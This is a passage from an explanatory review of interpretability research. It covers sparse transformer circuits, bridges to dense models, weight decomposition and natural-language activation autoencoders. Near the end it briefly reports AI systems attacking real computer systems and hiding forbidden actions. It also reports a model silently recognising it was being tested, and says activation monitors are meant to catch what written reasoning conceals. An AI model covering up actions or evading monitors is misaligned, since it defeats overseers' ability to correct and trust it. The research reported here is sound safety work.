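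Suppose the text has ten tokens, the query is 1, and the key is 5 on the opening mark and 0 elsewhere. The opening mark gets a weight of e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 9), or about 0.94. With values of +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs +0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines the answer.

The two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 edges in the whole model, and this circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues think that with so few connections, a researcher could find such a circuit without starting from a task. Some, but not all, of the circuit's nodes had the same meaning throughout the training text.

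### Counting brackets

A more complex circuit determines whether the model ends a Python list with "]" or "]]", depending on whether the list is flat or nested.

1. The embedding of "[", the list of numbers that represents the token on entry, writes to channels that act as bracket detectors.
2. An attention head with a query close to zero gives every token about the same weight. Its output is therefore the average of the detector over the whole text, which the model uses as a measure of nesting depth.
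3. A second head turns this average into a yes-or-no decision. If the average is low, nearly all of its attention goes to a built-in "sink" that contributes nothing. If it is high enough, the head writes a signal for "]]".

The explanation implies that the model doesn't keep a true count, so it should fail in predictable ways. The table uses invented text lengths and a threshold of 0.15.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
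|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | "]", correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | "]]", correct |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | "]", wrong |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | "]]", wrong |

Gao and colleagues confirmed both failures. A code comment with unmatched opening brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets, and very long nested lists made it use only one. The long lists caused the same error in the intact model and the pruned circuit, and the errors tracked the falling value of the channel that stores the average.

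This is the study's strongest evidence that the researchers understood something about the model, because they used their explanation to predict mistakes on inputs unlike the ones they had studied. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. Those models may compute the same kind of average, but long lists could also cause mistakes for other reasons.

The description is also incomplete. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, but it leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have 1,217 more. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could have traced this circuit without knowing the task in advance. They found the same difficulty with a circuit that tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. In that circuit, one attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value, and a later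 head uses the name to find that value.

### Pruning an ordinary model

These results qualify the claim that pruning makes a model's workings easier to see. The researchers applied the same mask search to both kinds of model, so the sparse model's circuits were much smaller because of how it was trained, not because of the search. Earlier researchers had used learned masks on dense models, but Gao and colleagues describe the resulting circuits as too large to interpret directly.

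Pruning an ordinary model can show which parts a task needs, and this is useful for deletion experiments. But each remaining neuron keeps its original mixture of functions and nearly all of its connections to the others that remain. Pruning for safety helps even less with interpretation. After Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights responsible for harmful answers, the rest of the network was as hard to interpret as before.

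### The cost of sparsity, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Chips multiply full matrices efficiently but handle scattered nonzero entries badly. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it, so they do not think anyone will train a frontier model this way. They also found it difficult to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

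Even in small models, the circuits for harder tasks spread a concept over several nodes that also did other jobs. Some nodes carried information in how strongly they were active, as the bracket average does, so an explanation has to cover their strength as well as when they switch on. None of the 20 tasks concerns safety, and behaviours such as deception may need enormous circuits or may have no simple description.

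To study models that people use, Gao and colleagues proposed bridges. They train a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model with the same number of layers. Before each attention and MLP step, an encoder translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder translates them back. The training objective rewards accurate translation. It also rewards the sparse model for keeping the output close to the dense model's in hybrid runs, where one model computes the early layers and the other computes the rest.

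The researchers tried this with a four-layer dense model. In its sparse partner, they found a channel that encodes whether a quotation mark is single or double. They gave both models a string with a double mark, shifted that channel towards its value for a single mark, and translated the shift into the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. The same procedure had a weaker effect in a second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon.

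So researchers can use a readable channel in the sparse model to find a direction that controls behaviour in the dense one, though this doesn't show that the dense model computes its answer through the same nine edges. Gao and colleagues suggest that training a bridged model on a narrow subject, such as refusal or deception, could save enough computation to make the approach useful for frontier models.

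### Explaining single weights

Mapping a circuit shows what its weights do for one task, but the same weights may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description can cover all the places in a model's training text where a single weight matters.

The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote 100 candidate rules, each a short Python function that predicts whether the weight should matter at a given token. For one weight in a model trained on children's stories, the affected passages clustered around words for speech, such as "called" and "shouted".

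To test a rule, the researchers deleted the weight everywhere and then restored it only where the rule applies. Recovery is the share of the damage that this repairs. Restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply gives the inverse, which should be low:

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.01, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply lowers the loss to 2.08, so the inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens. The limit on tokens excludes rules that always apply, which would have a recovery of 1 for any weight.

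With 100 candidates per weight, some rules will fit by luck, so the researchers retested each winning rule on new text. The strictest measure, in the last column, requires a reliably high average over ten further samples.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
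| Dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The best comparison is between the two story models, which Drori built with the same architecture. The code model and Pythia differ in their training text as well as their sparsity, so the larger gap between them is harder to interpret.

Sparse models also concentrate their abilities in fewer weights, so deleting a single weight has a larger effect that is easier to measure. About a quarter of their most influential weights passed the strict test, while the dense models had hardly any weights that influential. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that the sparse models did better than the dense ones at every level of influence, so this concentration can't explain the whole difference.

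Even in the best model, 85% of the surviving weights had no reliable short description. A successful description also covers only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

### Splitting a dense model's matrices into sparse ones

Another follow-up tries to obtain sparse circuits without training a sparse model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, take a trained weight matrix W and approximate it as a product:

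W ≈ AB

A and B can be large, and many or most of their entries are zero, whereas LoRA, which also uses a product of two matrices, makes them thin and dense. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from some of the inputs and writes to some of the outputs. The algorithm chooses A and B to keep hAB close to hW for typical activations h, within a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. It alternates between the two matrices, improving one while holding the other fixed.

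The researchers ranked the units by their estimated effect on a task, then looked for the smallest set that preserved the behaviour, or the smallest set whose removal ruined it. They used four standard tasks, including choosing a later year to complete a date range and choosing the right pronoun for a name. When they replaced one matrix in GPT-2 Small, their circuits needed fewer edges than those from two methods that train a replacement for part of the model. Their circuits also needed fewer edges in Qwen models, the largest of which had 27 billion weights, and their method needed less than 1% as much data.

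Any factorisation creates new units, so the advantage might not come from sparsity. To check, Yan and colleagues factorised the same GPT-2 matrix in two other ways that reproduce it exactly but leave A and B dense. One used singular value decomposition, a standard way to find a matrix's main directions, and the other used random directions. Both needed more edges than the sparse version.

This control shows that sparse connections matter, but the measure is biased towards them. The matrix links 3,072 neurons to 768 channels, so a single dense unit has up to 3,840 edges however useful it is. The sparse units are also too large for a person to read in the way that Gao and colleagues read the quotation circuit. The method produces about 767 of them for each such matrix in GPT-2 Small, so even with half of the matrix's entries deleted, each would have around 1,500 edges.

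Yan and colleagues also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small at once and compared the result with a sparse model trained from scratch.

| Method | Tokens used | Nonzero weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 4.2 million | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
| Decomposition, then fine-tuning | 20.6 million | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from scratch | 2.88 billion | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

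Fine-tuning changed only the nonzero entries, so the circuits stayed equally sparse. The token counts exclude GPT-2's original training, so the saving depends on that model already existing. On two tasks, the methods needed similar numbers of edges. On the other two, removing the selected circuit barely hurt the sparse-trained model, while the decomposed model's circuits still worked.

That comparison provides little evidence about the models that Gao and colleagues found readable, because the sparse-trained model in it had 68% of its weights at zero, compared with 99.9% in their sparsest models, and had no limit on active neurons.

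There is some evidence that the new units mean something. Of six units ranked highly for the date task, four responded mainly to numbers, quantities or measurements in unrelated text. But the researchers based these labels on only 2,048 tokens, and they warn against assuming that each unit is independent or has a single meaning.

### Whether ordinary neurons are readable already

Sparse training is a response to superposition. Researchers at the company Goodfire now dispute how serious that problem is. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that Cammarata presents as a working hypothesis, argues that researchers misread the early evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that 99–100% of them were after later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

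Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that was not specially trained for sparsity. On each input, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the model's experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main role, judging by which other components drove them and used their output. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. A second model used these descriptions to distinguish text that activated a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.

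Random text is an easy comparison because a vague description can often rule it out. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate the neurons' strong activations token by token. When a neuron was deleted, the simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that this method could possibly repair.

If these results hold up, researchers may not need sparse training to find meaningful parts, but they would still have to explain how the parts work together. Switching off weak activations leaves the weights dense, so a neuron with a clear description can still have thousands of connections. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really have several unrelated roles.

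### From full explanation to translation

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December), writes that the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be a full account of a network's mechanisms, built by breaking the network into interpretable components and describing how they interact. The team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

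Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. A model's written reasoning may therefore reveal less about what it is doing. He thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what led to those decisions.

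One of the team's newer tools translates activations directly into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One, V, turns an activation h into a written description. The other, R, has to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training reduces the error

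‖h − R(V(h))‖²

In pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with this tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than other agents did.

A description of an activation may indicate that a model represents its input as a possible test, but unlike a circuit, it doesn't show which components produced that representation or how it affects the answer. The training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. A low error shows that the text carries information about the activation, but the two copies could in principle use words to encode something other than what a human reader would take them to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods.

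Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could work on directly, and it measured progress by experiment. Sparse training is still one of the few approaches with which researchers have traced a behaviour through individual weights and used the result to predict a model's mistakes. So far, they have done this only for tasks as simple as closing a bracket.
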